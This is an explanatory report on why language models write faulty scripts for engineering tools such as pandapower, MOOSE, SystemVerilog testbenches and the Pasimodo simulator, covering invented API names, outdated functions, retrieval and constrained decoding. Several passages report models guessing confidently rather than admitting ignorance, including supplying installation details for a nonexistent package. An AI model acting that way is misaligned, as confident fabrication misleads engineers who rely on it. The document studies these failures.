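# Why Language Models Write Faulty Code for Specialised Engineering Tools

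## What engineering tool scripts are and how a language model writes them

Engineers use specialised software to work out how a design will behave before anyone builds it. A power-flow program calculates the voltages and currents in an electricity grid. A finite-element program calculates stress, heat or flow in a part by dividing it into many small cells. A chip-design program places and wires the components of a circuit on silicon. Many of these tools have windows and menus, but an engineer who needs to run the same study fifty times with small changes writes a script instead. In this report, a script means the code or input file that controls such a tool, in any language.

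Engineers increasingly ask large language models, programs that generate text and code from a written request, to write these scripts. The results often work for short, common jobs but often fail for longer or rarer ones. A script may call a command that the tool does not have, or it may run to the end but solve a different problem from the one the engineer described. These failures come partly from the nature of the scripts and partly from the way models produce text.

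### What a script controls

Some scripts use an ordinary programming language. Scripts for pandapower, a free library for power grids, use Python. The library's introductory script creates an empty network, adds two connection points ("buses") at 20 kilovolts, joins them with 2.5 kilometres of cable, attaches the outside grid to one and a one-megawatt load to the other, calls the function `runpp` to calculate the power flow, and prints the results. A script controls a tool through the tool's application programming interface (API), which consists of functions, parameters and result tables.

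Other tools have their own notation. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain-specific language (DSL) as a programming language for one field of application, which gives up generality for a compact way of expressing that field's ideas. Examples include Verilog, for circuits, and the input format of MOOSE, an open-source platform for physics simulation.

Both kinds differ from a textbook programming exercise because the tool keeps state. A pandapower network is a collection of tables, and most commands only change an entry in one of them. According to pandapower's *Getting Started*, `runpp` gathers the tables, solves the grid equations and writes the answers into separate result tables. Those result tables describe the grid as of the last calculation until the script calls `runpp` again.

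Order matters in these scripts because each command acts on the state left by earlier ones. LAMMPS, which simulates moving atoms and molecules, reads its input script one line at a time and executes each line immediately. In an example from its manual, a script sets the time step to 0.5 femtoseconds and then runs 100 steps twice. If the time-step line is moved between the two runs, the first run uses the default of 1.0, and the script simulates 150 femtoseconds instead of 100. Both versions are valid, but some orderings are not, since atoms must exist before a script can set their temperature.

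The meaning of a number in a script also depends on physical conventions. In pandapower's *Unit System and Conventions*, positive power means production for a generator and consumption for a load, and the library's standard cable types assume a 50-hertz grid. Pandapower 2.0 switched from kilowatts to megawatts, reversed the sign for generators and renamed some transformer parameters, so a script that was right for version 1 can be wrong for version 2.

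Public examples of such scripts are scarce. Zhou and colleagues note that DSL communities are small and often split across several active versions of a language. Commercial tools add a legal barrier. *iScript* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied scripts for the stage of chip design that lays a circuit out on silicon. A full production flow for this stage can take tens of thousands of lines of Tcl, a scripting language common in chip design, and the commands depend on one another. For instance, the regions for placing components have to fit the floorplan. Companies keep these scripts to themselves, so the commands rarely appear in training data. Testing a new script properly requires running the commercial program, which is expensive and subject to restrictions.

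### How a model writes code

A language model writes a script one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In pretraining, the model learns from huge amounts of text to predict each token from the ones before it. To write a script, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program running the model adds that token to the text and repeats these steps. The steps don't include checking function names against a list of functions that exist.

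When a model has written `pp.run` in a pandapower script, the correct next token is `pp`, which gives `pp.runpp`. But thousands of Python libraries contain names of the form `run_something`, while only one fairly small community uses `runpp`. The model might therefore give `_power` a probability of 45 per cent and `pp` 40 per cent (these figures are invented), and write `pp.run_powerflow`, which looks natural but does not exist in pandapower. Always choosing the most likely token ("greedy decoding") does not help, because that token is wrong here. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), by Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, cites earlier work by Spracklen and colleagues in which invented package names still appeared under greedy decoding. Each token also depends on those before it, so one wrong choice can lead to others, an effect that the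 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) compares to a snowball.

Theory gives a reason to expect more such errors where facts are rare. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model produces falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which can't be deduced from any pattern, at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The analysis gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that occur more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), using birthdays as an example. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The theorem applies only in part to API names, since many follow naming conventions that a model can learn, but the abbreviation in `runpp` is closer to an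 arbitrary fact.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove the habit of guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always has the higher expected score. The incentive is at least as strong in code, because a script with a gap fails its test just as a script with a wrong name does.

A grammar can prevent a language model from inventing names. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built one from the documentation of Python libraries and set the probability of every token that broke it to zero. If such a grammar included `runpp` but not `run_powerflow`, the model could not write `run_powerflow`, but it could still write a wrong number or put two valid calls in the wrong order.

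### Retrieval

The more common remedy is to give the model the relevant page of the manual. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, does this in five steps.

1. A program cuts the documentation into chunks, short passages that might each describe one function.
2. An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.
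3. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector *q*. The program compares *q* with each chunk's vector *c*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, (*q*·*c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|), which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.
4. The program ranks the chunks by this score and keeps the best *k*, the "top k".
5. It adds those chunks to the prompt, and the model generates the script token by token as before.

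When the prompt includes the entry for `runpp`, the model has the correct name to draw on and is more likely to write `pp` after `pp.run`.

Each step can go wrong. Chunks and requests must be processed in the same way before embedding, or their vectors stop being comparable. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes generated code that broke this condition, ran without an error and failed every test. Choosing *k* means balancing the risk of missing something useful against the risk of giving the model too much text. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) sets *k* at 10 in a ranker that predicts which pandapower functions a request needs, because longer lists recovered few further functions. Retrieval can also fail when a request and the manual use different words. An engineer who wants to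 "take each cable out in turn" uses none of the words in the title of the relevant manual page, "Contingency analysis". A ranker that counts shared keywords may miss that page. An embedding is more likely to find it, though neither method can retrieve a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Eight lines with four faults

Suppose a substation feeds a village at 20 kilovolts through two parallel cables of equal impedance, an old one that can carry 100 amperes and a new one that can carry 250. The village draws 5 megawatts. An engineer asks: "Add a 1-megawatt solar plant at the village. Take each cable out in turn and report the highest loading, in per cent, on the cable that remains." With pandapower loaded under its usual short name `pp`, and the old cable first in the table, a model might write:

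```
1  net = pp.from_json("village.json")
2  pp.create_sgen(net, bus=2, p_mw=-1)
3  pp.run_powerflow(net)
4  worst = 0
5  for cable in net.line.index:
6      net.line.loc[cable, "in_service"] = False
7      worst = max(worst, net.res_line.loading_percent.max())
8  print(worst)
```

Line 3 contains the **invented command**, also called a hallucinated API. Python stops there with an `AttributeError`, which means that the name does not exist. Miranda-Pena and colleagues sort such faults by the error message they cause. A missing library gives a "module not found" error, an imaginary function gives an attribute or import error, and an imaginary parameter gives a type error. Wu and colleagues found that models also wrote nearly correct names for OpenDSS, another grid simulator, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`.

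Line 2 has a **misused parameter**. The function `create_sgen` and its parameter `p_mw` are real, but the minus sign follows the version 1 convention. Under the current convention, it makes the solar plant consume a megawatt. The script still runs because negative values are allowed. Other misuses stop the script. For example, pandapower's *Load* page lists `p_mw` as required for a load, so a call with only the old `p_kw` fails.

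The **broken unstated rule** is in the loop. Line 6 switches a cable off and no line switches it back on, so both cables are off on the second pass. Engineers assume that the old cable returns to service before the new one goes out, and the ready-made function in pandapower's *Contingency analysis* works that way. A hand-written loop has to switch the cable back on explicitly, but the request doesn't include that instruction. Unstated rules can also be matters of professional judgement. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed two experts at Siemens, one of whom held that a plot of an optimisation's history should show at most two variables.

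The last error is a **missing dependent step**. Line 7 reads the result table, but the script has not run a calculation since line 6 changed the grid, so the table still describes the village with both cables working. This is an implicit dependency, meaning one that the description of a single command does not show. pandapower's *Running a Short-Circuit Calculation* has another in its example of a minimum-current calculation. The example first sets two properties of the outside grid and the final temperature of the lines, none of which are parameters of the function.

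The table shows what happens as someone repairs the faults one by one. The figures come from the formula current = power / (√3 × voltage), which ignores losses.

| Repairs so far | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops at line 3 |
| `runpp` replaces the invented command | Prints about 87 |
| The loop also runs a power flow after line 6 | Prints about 69 |
| The loop also restores each cable | Prints about 173 |
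| The solar plant also has the right sign | Prints about 115 |

Only the invented command stops the run. The old cable would actually be overloaded by about 15 per cent, but the first two results, 87 and 69, both look safe. Adding the missing power flow makes the answer less accurate, because the other two faults remain.

Self-debugging, in which a program returns the model's code to it with the error message and asks it to try again, has the same limit. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes the general scheme as a loop of generating, validating and repairing code until the result passes or the number of attempts reaches a set limit. Most of the benefit comes early. One such system, discussed in *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), allowed ten attempts, but successful repairs typically took no more than three. With the village script, the model would receive the `AttributeError` and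 replace the command with `runpp`. The script would then run without errors, and the loop would end with 87 as its answer.

### The ladder of correctness

How good a script is therefore depends on how far someone checks it, and the checks form a ladder.

At the lowest level, the script *parses*, meaning it obeys the grammar of its language, as all eight lines above do. At the next level, it *runs* to the end without an error. The share of scripts that do so is the execution rate. These lower checks don't depend on what the engineer wanted, so a tool can automate them and start with those that need the least computation. The assistant in *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) first looks for unbalanced brackets and duplicate blocks in a MOOSE input file. It then checks the names of objects and parameters against the local installation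 and has MOOSE check the input. It starts a short test run or a full simulation only after these checks, and only on request.

On the third rung, the script *returns the expected number*. Checking this requires an oracle, which is whatever decides that an output is correct, whether a reference result, a test, a proof or an expert. Wu and colleagues ran a trusted program for each task and accepted a decimal answer if it was within about one per cent of the program's result. First-pass accuracy is the share of tasks that pass on the first script, before any repair.

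At the top, the script *performs the requested analysis*. A matching number is good evidence of this but doesn't guarantee it. In the village, a script that takes out only the new cable and never tests the old one also prints 115, which is right for this grid but may be wrong for the next. Wu and colleagues had practising power engineers review programs flagged by an automatic check, and estimated that about one in five matching answers came from the wrong workflow. A script that runs without error but gives a wrong result is a silent failure. Simulation is prone to these failures because a solver that converges has solved some set of equations, but not necessarily the intended one, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*.

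The rungs do not always come in this order. In a trial of ten MOOSE problems with known solutions, *MOOSEnger* (2026) reports that all ten generated inputs represented the requested physics, but two failed to run. One mistake was putting function names where MOOSE accepts only numbers.

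## Invented commands in rarely used and recently changed libraries

If models write `run_powerflow` because `runpp` is rare in their training data, they should make fewer such mistakes with functions that appear often in public code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), using Python libraries that control cloud services, such as storage and databases on Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. They built 622 short tasks, each of which gives the model the opening lines of a script and a comment describing the next call, which the model has to write.

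### How rarity affects accuracy

The researchers counted how often each function's name occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for pretraining models. They classed each function as rare (at most 10 occurrences), medium (11 to 100) or common (more than 100). To score a call, they made an empty copy of the function with the same parameters and checked whether Python could match the call's arguments to it. This check catches invented names and parameters but not wrong values, so it would accept the solar plant with the minus sign.

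| Model | Valid calls, common functions | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |

The small model StarCoder2-3B is 9 points behind GPT-4o on common functions and 27 points behind on rare ones. General programming skill doesn't prevent errors on rare functions, since GPT-4o makes them despite solving 90 per cent of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. When GPT-4o failed on a rare function, 53 per cent of its calls named a function that does not exist, 34 per cent passed arguments that the right function does not accept, and 13 per cent used a real function that does something else.

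Rare functions might be harder to call than common ones. To limit this effect, Jain and colleagues chose functions with few and with many required arguments in every class. Their counts are rough because they are based on matching names and cover only one public collection. A more direct method is to test a model on each function separately, as Wu and colleagues did for pandapower.

The researchers also measured how an invented function name affects the code a model writes after it. They cut off 171 real programs just after a function name, replaced some of the names with invented ones (`fetch_item` for `get_item`, for example) and had models continue the code. The continuations were slightly less similar to the original code after an invented name. For the largest StarCoder2 model, similarity fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

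### When documentation helps and when it hurts

The same study tested retrieval with one change to the usual procedure. The model first writes a trial call, and a program uses the names in that call to search the documentation. The program then adds what it finds to the prompt, and the model writes the call again.

With a perfect search, the share of valid calls depended heavily on what the retrieved text contained. Without help, 42 per cent of StarCoder2-3B's calls were valid. This rose to 53 per cent when the prompt included only the correct function's name, and to 87 per cent when it also listed the required and optional arguments. The full documentation page gave 89 per cent but took about 685 tokens, compared with 53 for the list.

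Real searches make mistakes, so Jain and colleagues also built a retriever that found the right entry only half the time. With it, GPT-4o's share of valid calls rose from 39 to 48 per cent on rare functions but fell from 94 to 55 per cent on common ones. A wrong entry does little harm when the model would probably have guessed wrong anyway, but it misleads the model on a common function that it would have called correctly from memory. With StarCoder2-3B, retrieval reduced accuracy on common functions unless the retriever was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

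The researchers therefore added documentation only if the function name in the trial call was missing from an index of all real names or the model had low confidence in it. They counted confidence as low when the lowest probability among the name's tokens was below 0.8. In the earlier example, where the model gave `_power` a probability of 45 per cent, both checks would have triggered a search. With this method, GPT-4o needed documentation for 3 per cent of the common functions and 51 per cent of the rare ones, and its share of valid calls reached 94 per cent on common functions and 55 per cent on rare ones. The method still misses cases where the model confidently picks a real function that does the wrong thing.

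### Functions that changed after training

Models make errors even with NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, which are among the most widely used Python libraries. Functions in these libraries change between versions, and a model's training data may contain thousands of examples of the old form. A prompt that correctly describes the new form then contradicts what the model learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

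Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes that developers made to popular Python libraries after December 2023. Of these, 45 withdrew a function in favour of another, 128 changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and 97 added a new function. They chose 11 older models, including GPT-4o mini. These models' training data probably ended before the changes, so they could learn about a change only from the prompt, which asked for a short script using the new or changed function.

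When the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, 75 per cent of the scripts adopted it at least in part, and 43 per cent of those ran. Adding the function's documentation raised the two figures to 93 and 66 per cent. Across all 2,970 scripts, about a third ran with the description alone and 58 per cent with the documentation. Models had the most trouble with functions whose parameters had been modified, probably because the familiar name leads them to call the function the old way.

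Models relied entirely on the old version less often than these figures might suggest. Ashik and colleagues examined the failures that remained under their best prompt, which included the documentation and told the model to reason first and check its script afterwards. Only 195 scripts failed to adopt the change. In 82 of them the model left out what the update required, in 24 it mixed old and new, and in 32, about one in a hundred of all scripts, it used only the old function.

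Far more scripts, 781, adopted the change but failed to run. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to sort these failures by cause. Wrong parameters accounted for 27 per cent, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns accounted for 16 per cent. Nearly half were mistakes unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors.

Two scripts by GPT-4o mini show the difference between ignoring a change and adopting it incorrectly. NumPy 2.0 introduced the function `unique_values`. Although the prompt contained its documentation, the model called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. In the other script, the model correctly called SciPy's new integration function, `cubature`, but set its `rule` parameter to `'genz-malek'`, a value Ashik and colleagues classify as invented. It closely resembles the name of a real method, the Genz–Malik rule, but that rule is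 for integrals in two or more dimensions, and the script's integral had only one.

### Do newer models still invent names?

Newer models still have trouble with functions that have changed, though the wrong names they choose mostly belong to real functions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The tasks included filling in a missing call in real code, naming a function from its description and recalling its parameters. Even the two newest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Across the models, the gap was widest for the latest library versions. Stating the required version in the prompt did not measurably improve scores, but adding a description of the function with its name removed raised them by 10 to 20 points.

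The most frequent error was a real function from the same library that did not fit the task. Some of the wrong parameters would have been right in another version. These results measure memory, because the researchers gave the models no tools and no time to reason before answering. An assistant that can inspect the installed library should do better if it does so. Cipollone and colleagues argue that it often won't, because an assistant checks only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated function that still runs gives no warning. Familiarity can similarly mislead a model into writing for an ordinary plotting library inside a tool that cannot run it.

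The same pattern appears with software that changes quickly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 100 generated files that used libraries for building AI applications. They found import errors in 84. Only 12 per cent of the errors were invented names, while 41 per cent were real components imported from the wrong place. In one short program, GPT-5.2 imported components from the wrong place three times because the library LangChain had moved them.

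Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that looks up current documentation before the model writes code and checks the code afterwards. On 300 tasks, it cut GPT-5's library errors from 168 to 104 and raised the share of files that compiled from 81 to 85 per cent. When the system ran on DeepSeek-V3, removing the documentation lookup raised the number of errors from 114 to 177, a larger rise than removing any other component caused.

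Everyday programming shows the same distinction between real and invented names. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) drew on software project histories, developers' conversations with AI and interviews. It counted 36 cases where the model called a real but unsuitable function and 32 where it called the right function with the wrong parameters, separately from calls to functions that do not exist. In one project, GitHub's Copilot had called `selectRelevantChunks`, a real function, where the program needed `selectChunks`. The developer who fixed the mistake had first suspected a wrong type, whereas an invented name would have produced an error message that pointed to it.

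Strong models rarely invent anything when they can try out an unfamiliar function and see its results. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), hallucination accounted for 0.7 per cent of the failures of the three strongest models, which included Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. In 43 per cent of the failures, the model accepted an explanation of the function that contradicted examples it had already seen.

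Models still invent details when the request contains a false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 of them gave it. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described another imaginary package as Microsoft's, which could persuade a reader not to check. An engineer who asks for a half-remembered command by the wrong name may therefore get a confidently presented script that uses that name.

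### Three prompts for a windscreen wiper

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) studied how much information a model needs before it stops inventing names. They used one task from the car industry, which was to write a Python program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use the COVESA Vehicle Signal Specification, a standard list of names for a car's sensors and controls. It needed only two of these signals: `Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen`, which reports whether the bonnet is open, and `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`, which controls the wipers.

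The first prompt was a single sentence. The second added a list of 20 signals that might be relevant. The third also supplied a code skeleton with the imports and overall structure in place and gaps for the model to fill. After each attempt, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to four times. The researchers scored every version out of 1.0, subtracting 0.2 for errors such as missing imports and 0.1 for a wrong or misused signal. The table gives the first and last scores of the three strongest models.

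| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| With 20 signals | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| With signals and skeleton | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

With the one-sentence prompt, all three models invented signals. The signal list stopped this, but the models then picked `Wiping.System.Mode`, a real signal with a similar name, instead of `Wiping.Mode`. They also kept inventing parts of the software library that connects the program to the car, because the list did not cover it. One Codex program ran without errors but left the wipers on.

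The skeleton supplied the correct library imports, so the remaining mistakes concerned the signals. GPT-4.1 first wrote a number to a signal that takes text, and succeeded on its second attempt. GPT-4o tried to set a signal that programs can only read, then chose the wrong wiper signal, and succeeded on its third attempt. Codex repeated the wrong choice, and its final answer was that the task was impossible with the signals provided, although the other two models had solved it with the same signals. Seven smaller models that the researchers ran themselves produced no sensible code with any prompt.

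One task and a custom score cannot give a general success rate, and the models are now old. The sequence is still informative because each addition removed the errors it covered and left the others. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software, found a similar shift in the programming language Go. With more context, models invented fewer packages, but a larger share of their inventions were methods that do not exist on real types.

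### Blocking invalid calls

Listing the right names in a prompt only makes a model more likely to use them, whereas constrained decoding prevents it from generating wrong ones. The grammar that Miranda-Pena and colleagues built for Python libraries is one example of this method. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) applied it to web APIs, which programs use to send requests to services such as Slack or Google Calendar. Providers usually publish a machine-readable specification of every address, request type and parameter that the service accepts.

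The researchers' software converts this specification into regular expressions, which are patterns that text either matches or doesn't. As with the Python grammar, the software blocks any token that would break the pattern. Once the model has written the request type, it can write only addresses that accept that type, and then only parameters that belong to the chosen address. It cannot close the parameter list until it has written every required parameter.

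Maninger and colleagues tested 24 open models on 395 tasks across four services. Constraints reduced the share of requests that used a nonexistent combination of address and request type from 31 per cent to zero. Constraints also raised the average share of correct requests from 13 to 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for retrieval. When the prompt gave the address and the model had only to fill in the parameters, constraints raised the share of correct requests from 26 to 57 per cent. In this setting, the largest Code Llama model reached 72 per cent with constraints, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-4o without them.

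Retrieval had little effect on accuracy in that second setting because models tended to use every parameter they saw. For example, the documentation for Asana, a project-planning service, lists the optional setting `opt_pretty` under every address. The setting makes replies easier for people to read, and models added it to requests that didn't need it. Combining retrieval with constraints gave the best single result on complete requests, 67 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, but lowered some models' accuracy.

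Even with constraints, most complete requests were wrong. A legal request can still go to the wrong address or contain the wrong value. Constraints also made slightly more code fail to run, possibly because they force a model away from the wording it would normally use. The benefit was smaller on 28 tasks from real projects, where 6 of 23 models did worse with constraints.

Some rules are difficult or impossible to write as regular expressions. The constraints also cover only the request itself, so if the script passes a variable as a parameter, the software can't control the value that an earlier line gave it. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step, so the researchers could not use it with OpenAI's closed models. Their prototype slowed generation from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, although other implementations of constrained decoding add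 almost no delay.

### Letting fixed rules write the code

A more radical approach is to keep the model from writing most of the code. *HAVEN* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for testbenches, the programs engineers use to check a chip design before manufacture. A testbench feeds signals into a simulated circuit and records how it responds. Engineers usually write testbenches in the hardware language SystemVerilog, following a framework of standard components called the Universal Verification Methodology.

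Models make characteristic errors in specialised code because it is rare in their training data. In SystemVerilog, for instance, an assignment with `=` takes effect immediately, while one with `<=` waits until the end of the current time step. Confusing them can break the exchange of signals between the testbench and the circuit.

In HAVEN, the model reads the design's specification and fills in a structured document with the names and widths of the signals and the type of connection, or bus, that the circuit uses. A program then produces nearly all of the testbench by inserting these details into fixed templates, which contain the correct timing for each bus. The program also creates a standard set of tests without the model.

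For its second task, the model receives a report of what those tests missed and writes more tests in a small domain-specific language. The language has ten kinds of step, such as writing a value to a register, waiting for a condition or trying every value in a list. For a controller used in vehicle networks, the report showed that no test had checked the transmission status. The model wrote one step to load the transmit buffer and another to read the status register until a certain bit confirmed that the message had been sent. Fixed rules translated these steps into SystemVerilog and rejected any signal that the design did not have.

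Meng and colleagues ran HAVEN with GPT-5.2 on 19 open-source designs of 180 to about 11,000 lines. All 19 testbenches compiled after an average of about two rounds of repair to the one component that the model wrote itself. When the researchers switched off the templates for three of the designs and let the model write everything, none of the three testbenches compiled.

The standard tests alone exercised 84.6 per cent of the designs' code on average, and the model's additions raised this to 90.6 per cent. Functional coverage, the share of listed behaviours that the tests triggered, rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. HAVEN writes that list itself, so code coverage is the more independent measure. Neither measures how many faults the tests would catch. A testbench cost about 37 cents in model fees.

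Meng and colleagues report that three of the 19 designs needed more than the ten steps could express: a memory controller (84 per cent code coverage), an Ethernet controller (82 per cent) and a data-compression circuit (77 per cent). Testing them fully requires setup in several phases, chains of memory transfers or tests that branch according to an earlier result, but HAVEN's format allows only a straight sequence of steps. Another design, a controller for a bus shared by several devices, reached only 76 per cent because its tests need two coordinated senders.

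Each new type of bus also needs its own templates. The researchers wrote all of theirs in about an hour with AI assistance and checked the timing by hand. They plan to add branching to the format, which would also give the model more ways to write a valid test that checks the wrong thing.

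## Pasimodo: answering from the manual of a closed-source simulator

The libraries in the previous section are public, so even their rare functions may have appeared in a model's training data. That is much less likely for Pasimodo, a closed-source simulator from the University of Stuttgart. It calculates how sand, gravel or liquids move by treating the material as many particles. Users describe each simulation in XML, a text format that labels data with tags.

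In 2025, researchers at Stuttgart tested whether retrieval could make up for the missing training data. They first asked three models about Pasimodo without supplying any documents. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, replied that the user probably meant Quasimodo, the bell-ringer of Notre-Dame. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave correct general descriptions, with websites as their sources.

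All three models date from 2024, and current ones would make fewer mistakes. The experiments are still useful because the researchers could see which passages a system had retrieved and so trace many of the faults to the documents or the search.

### The two systems and their documents

The researchers compared two ready-made retrieval systems, NotebookLM and AnythingLLM. NotebookLM is a Google service that ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. AnythingLLM is an open-source program, which they installed with Llama 3.2 3B on their own computer so that no confidential material would leave it. The computer's graphics card had 12 gigabytes of memory, too little for models with seven billion parameters or more.

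Both systems received the example input files and the wiki with tutorials that new students get. At first, NotebookLM removed all the XML tags from the uploaded plain text files. These tags are the syntax of a Pasimodo file, so the answers were useless. Printing the same text to PDF before uploading it solved the problem.

By default, AnythingLLM retrieves four chunks of 1,000 characters each, so the model received about 600 words at a time from a collection of several hundred thousand. Google does not disclose how much text NotebookLM retrieves, but the tool's citations suggest that it retrieves more and longer passages. The two systems differed in both model and retrieval, so the experiments can't show how much each difference contributed, unlike the controlled comparison that Wu and colleagues made with pandapower.

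### A liquid with the properties of oil

The first question that went beyond repeating the wiki was how to define a liquid with the properties of oil. The documents use water in their fluid examples, so the systems had to adapt what they found.

Pasimodo simulates liquids with smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH). Each particle stands for a small amount of liquid, and the program calculates the density and pressure at each particle from the particles around it. The component `SPH_Fluid` holds the liquid's properties. NotebookLM named the three that matter (viscosity, density and the speed of sound) and gave a realistic range for each, such as 800 to 950 kilograms per cubic metre for density.

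AnythingLLM gave less explanation but added an example, which had the wrong syntax. It wrote `reference_density: 800.0` on its own line, where Pasimodo expects an attribute inside the tag, `reference_density="800.0"`. The mistake is explained by what the search retrieved. The highest-ranked chunk was a list of the component's properties from a tutorial, and none of the four chunks contained an actual `SPH_Fluid` definition. The search worked as designed, because a list of a fluid's properties is very close in meaning to a question about them, but it did not give the model the notation.

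### A complete input file

The researchers then asked for a full input file for a simulation with an SPH particle and the properties of oil. AnythingLLM retrieved different chunks for this request, and this time its `SPH_Fluid` definition was correct. Both systems produced files with valid syntax, but neither file was right.

One fault in AnythingLLM's file came from a truncated chunk. Each SPH particle interacts only with nearby particles, so the file needs a neighbourhood search component to find them. The retrieved chunk apparently ended after the first line of that component's definition, before its attributes. The model filled in attributes called `n` and `v`, which Pasimodo files use to define constants. It also copied the documentation's misspelling "Neighboorhood", so it was following the retrieved text closely up to the point where it ended.

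The file also used undefined variables, including `height`, `density_in` and `single_mass`. This probably happened because a Pasimodo file defines its constants in a separate section, so a short chunk from elsewhere in an example can contain the lines that use a constant without the line that defines it. The section that should have described how the liquid's particles interact contained only a comment inviting the user to add something.

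NotebookLM defined all its variables and included the interaction between particles, but it used an outdated formulation of that interaction, which the documentation lists next to the current one. Longer chunks would not prevent this fault and might make it more likely, since a longer passage can include both versions. Embeddings cannot reliably distinguish the versions either, because old and new descriptions of the same component have nearly the same meaning. Both versions came from the manual here, whereas in the previous section the old version of a function came from the model's training and the new one from the prompt.

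### The speed of sound

NotebookLM's other fault was setting the speed of sound to 1,400 metres per second. This is realistic for oil, but the simulation needs a much lower, artificial value.

Real liquids hardly compress, but many SPH programs treat them as slightly compressible so that they can calculate the pressure directly from small changes in density. The speed of sound sets how strongly the simulated liquid resists compression. If *v* is the highest flow speed in the simulation and *c* is the speed of sound, the density varies by a fraction of roughly (*v*/*c*)². A common rule is to set *c* to about ten times *v*, which keeps the variation near 1 per cent.

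If a column of water one metre high collapses, as when a dam breaks, the fastest flow is about √(2 × 9.81 × 1) = 4.4 metres per second. The rule therefore gives a speed of sound of about 44 metres per second.

The choice matters because of the time step, the small interval by which the program advances the simulation. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smoothing length, which sets how far a particle's influence reaches. NotebookLM's file used a smoothing length of 0.01 metres, so the step had to be shorter than that length divided by the speed of sound.

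| | Artificial value | Physical value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound | 44 m/s | 1,400 m/s |
| Density variation at 4.4 m/s | about 1% | about 0.001% |
| Longest time step | 0.23 milliseconds | 0.007 milliseconds |
| Steps per simulated second | about 4,400 | 140,000 |

For safety, programs use only a fraction of the limit, which raises both step counts in the same proportion. With the physical value, the simulation needs about 32 times as many steps, so a one-hour job takes more than a day. The extra accuracy in density makes no visible difference to the flow. If the user keeps a time step chosen for 44 metres per second, the calculation becomes unstable and the results are meaningless. The slow version runs without an error message, so self-debugging would have no error to correct.

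The wiki and the examples do not explain how to choose the speed of sound, an unstated rule like those that Ulan uulu and colleagues collected from experts at Siemens. The institute has always referred students to the research literature on SPH for this. The researchers did not ask NotebookLM to correct the value, because the documents they had supplied gave it no basis for a better one. They concluded that the documentation needed improving.

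AnythingLLM came closer to the right value by copying the formula 10 × √(2 × 9.81 × height) from one of its chunks, which apparently came from an example of a bursting dam. The model did not define `height` in its file. Even with a height, the formula suits only liquid that falls under its own weight. When a pump pushes oil through a pipe, the fastest flow has little to do with the height of the liquid. A user who does not know the rule behind the formula can't tell that it doesn't apply here.

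### Correcting the files by chat

The researchers next pointed out the faults and asked both systems to fix them. When they told NotebookLM that it had used an older version of the particle interaction, it switched to the current one.

They asked AnythingLLM to define the missing variables, correct the neighbourhood search and add the missing interaction. The new file was worse. It used more undefined variables, such as `fluid_mass_in`, and added more incorrect attributes to the neighbourhood search. It also set the mass of a single particle to `fluid_mass_in`, which it divided by the liquid's volume to get the density, so each particle would weigh as much as all the liquid. Supplying a correct example of the neighbourhood search did not help.

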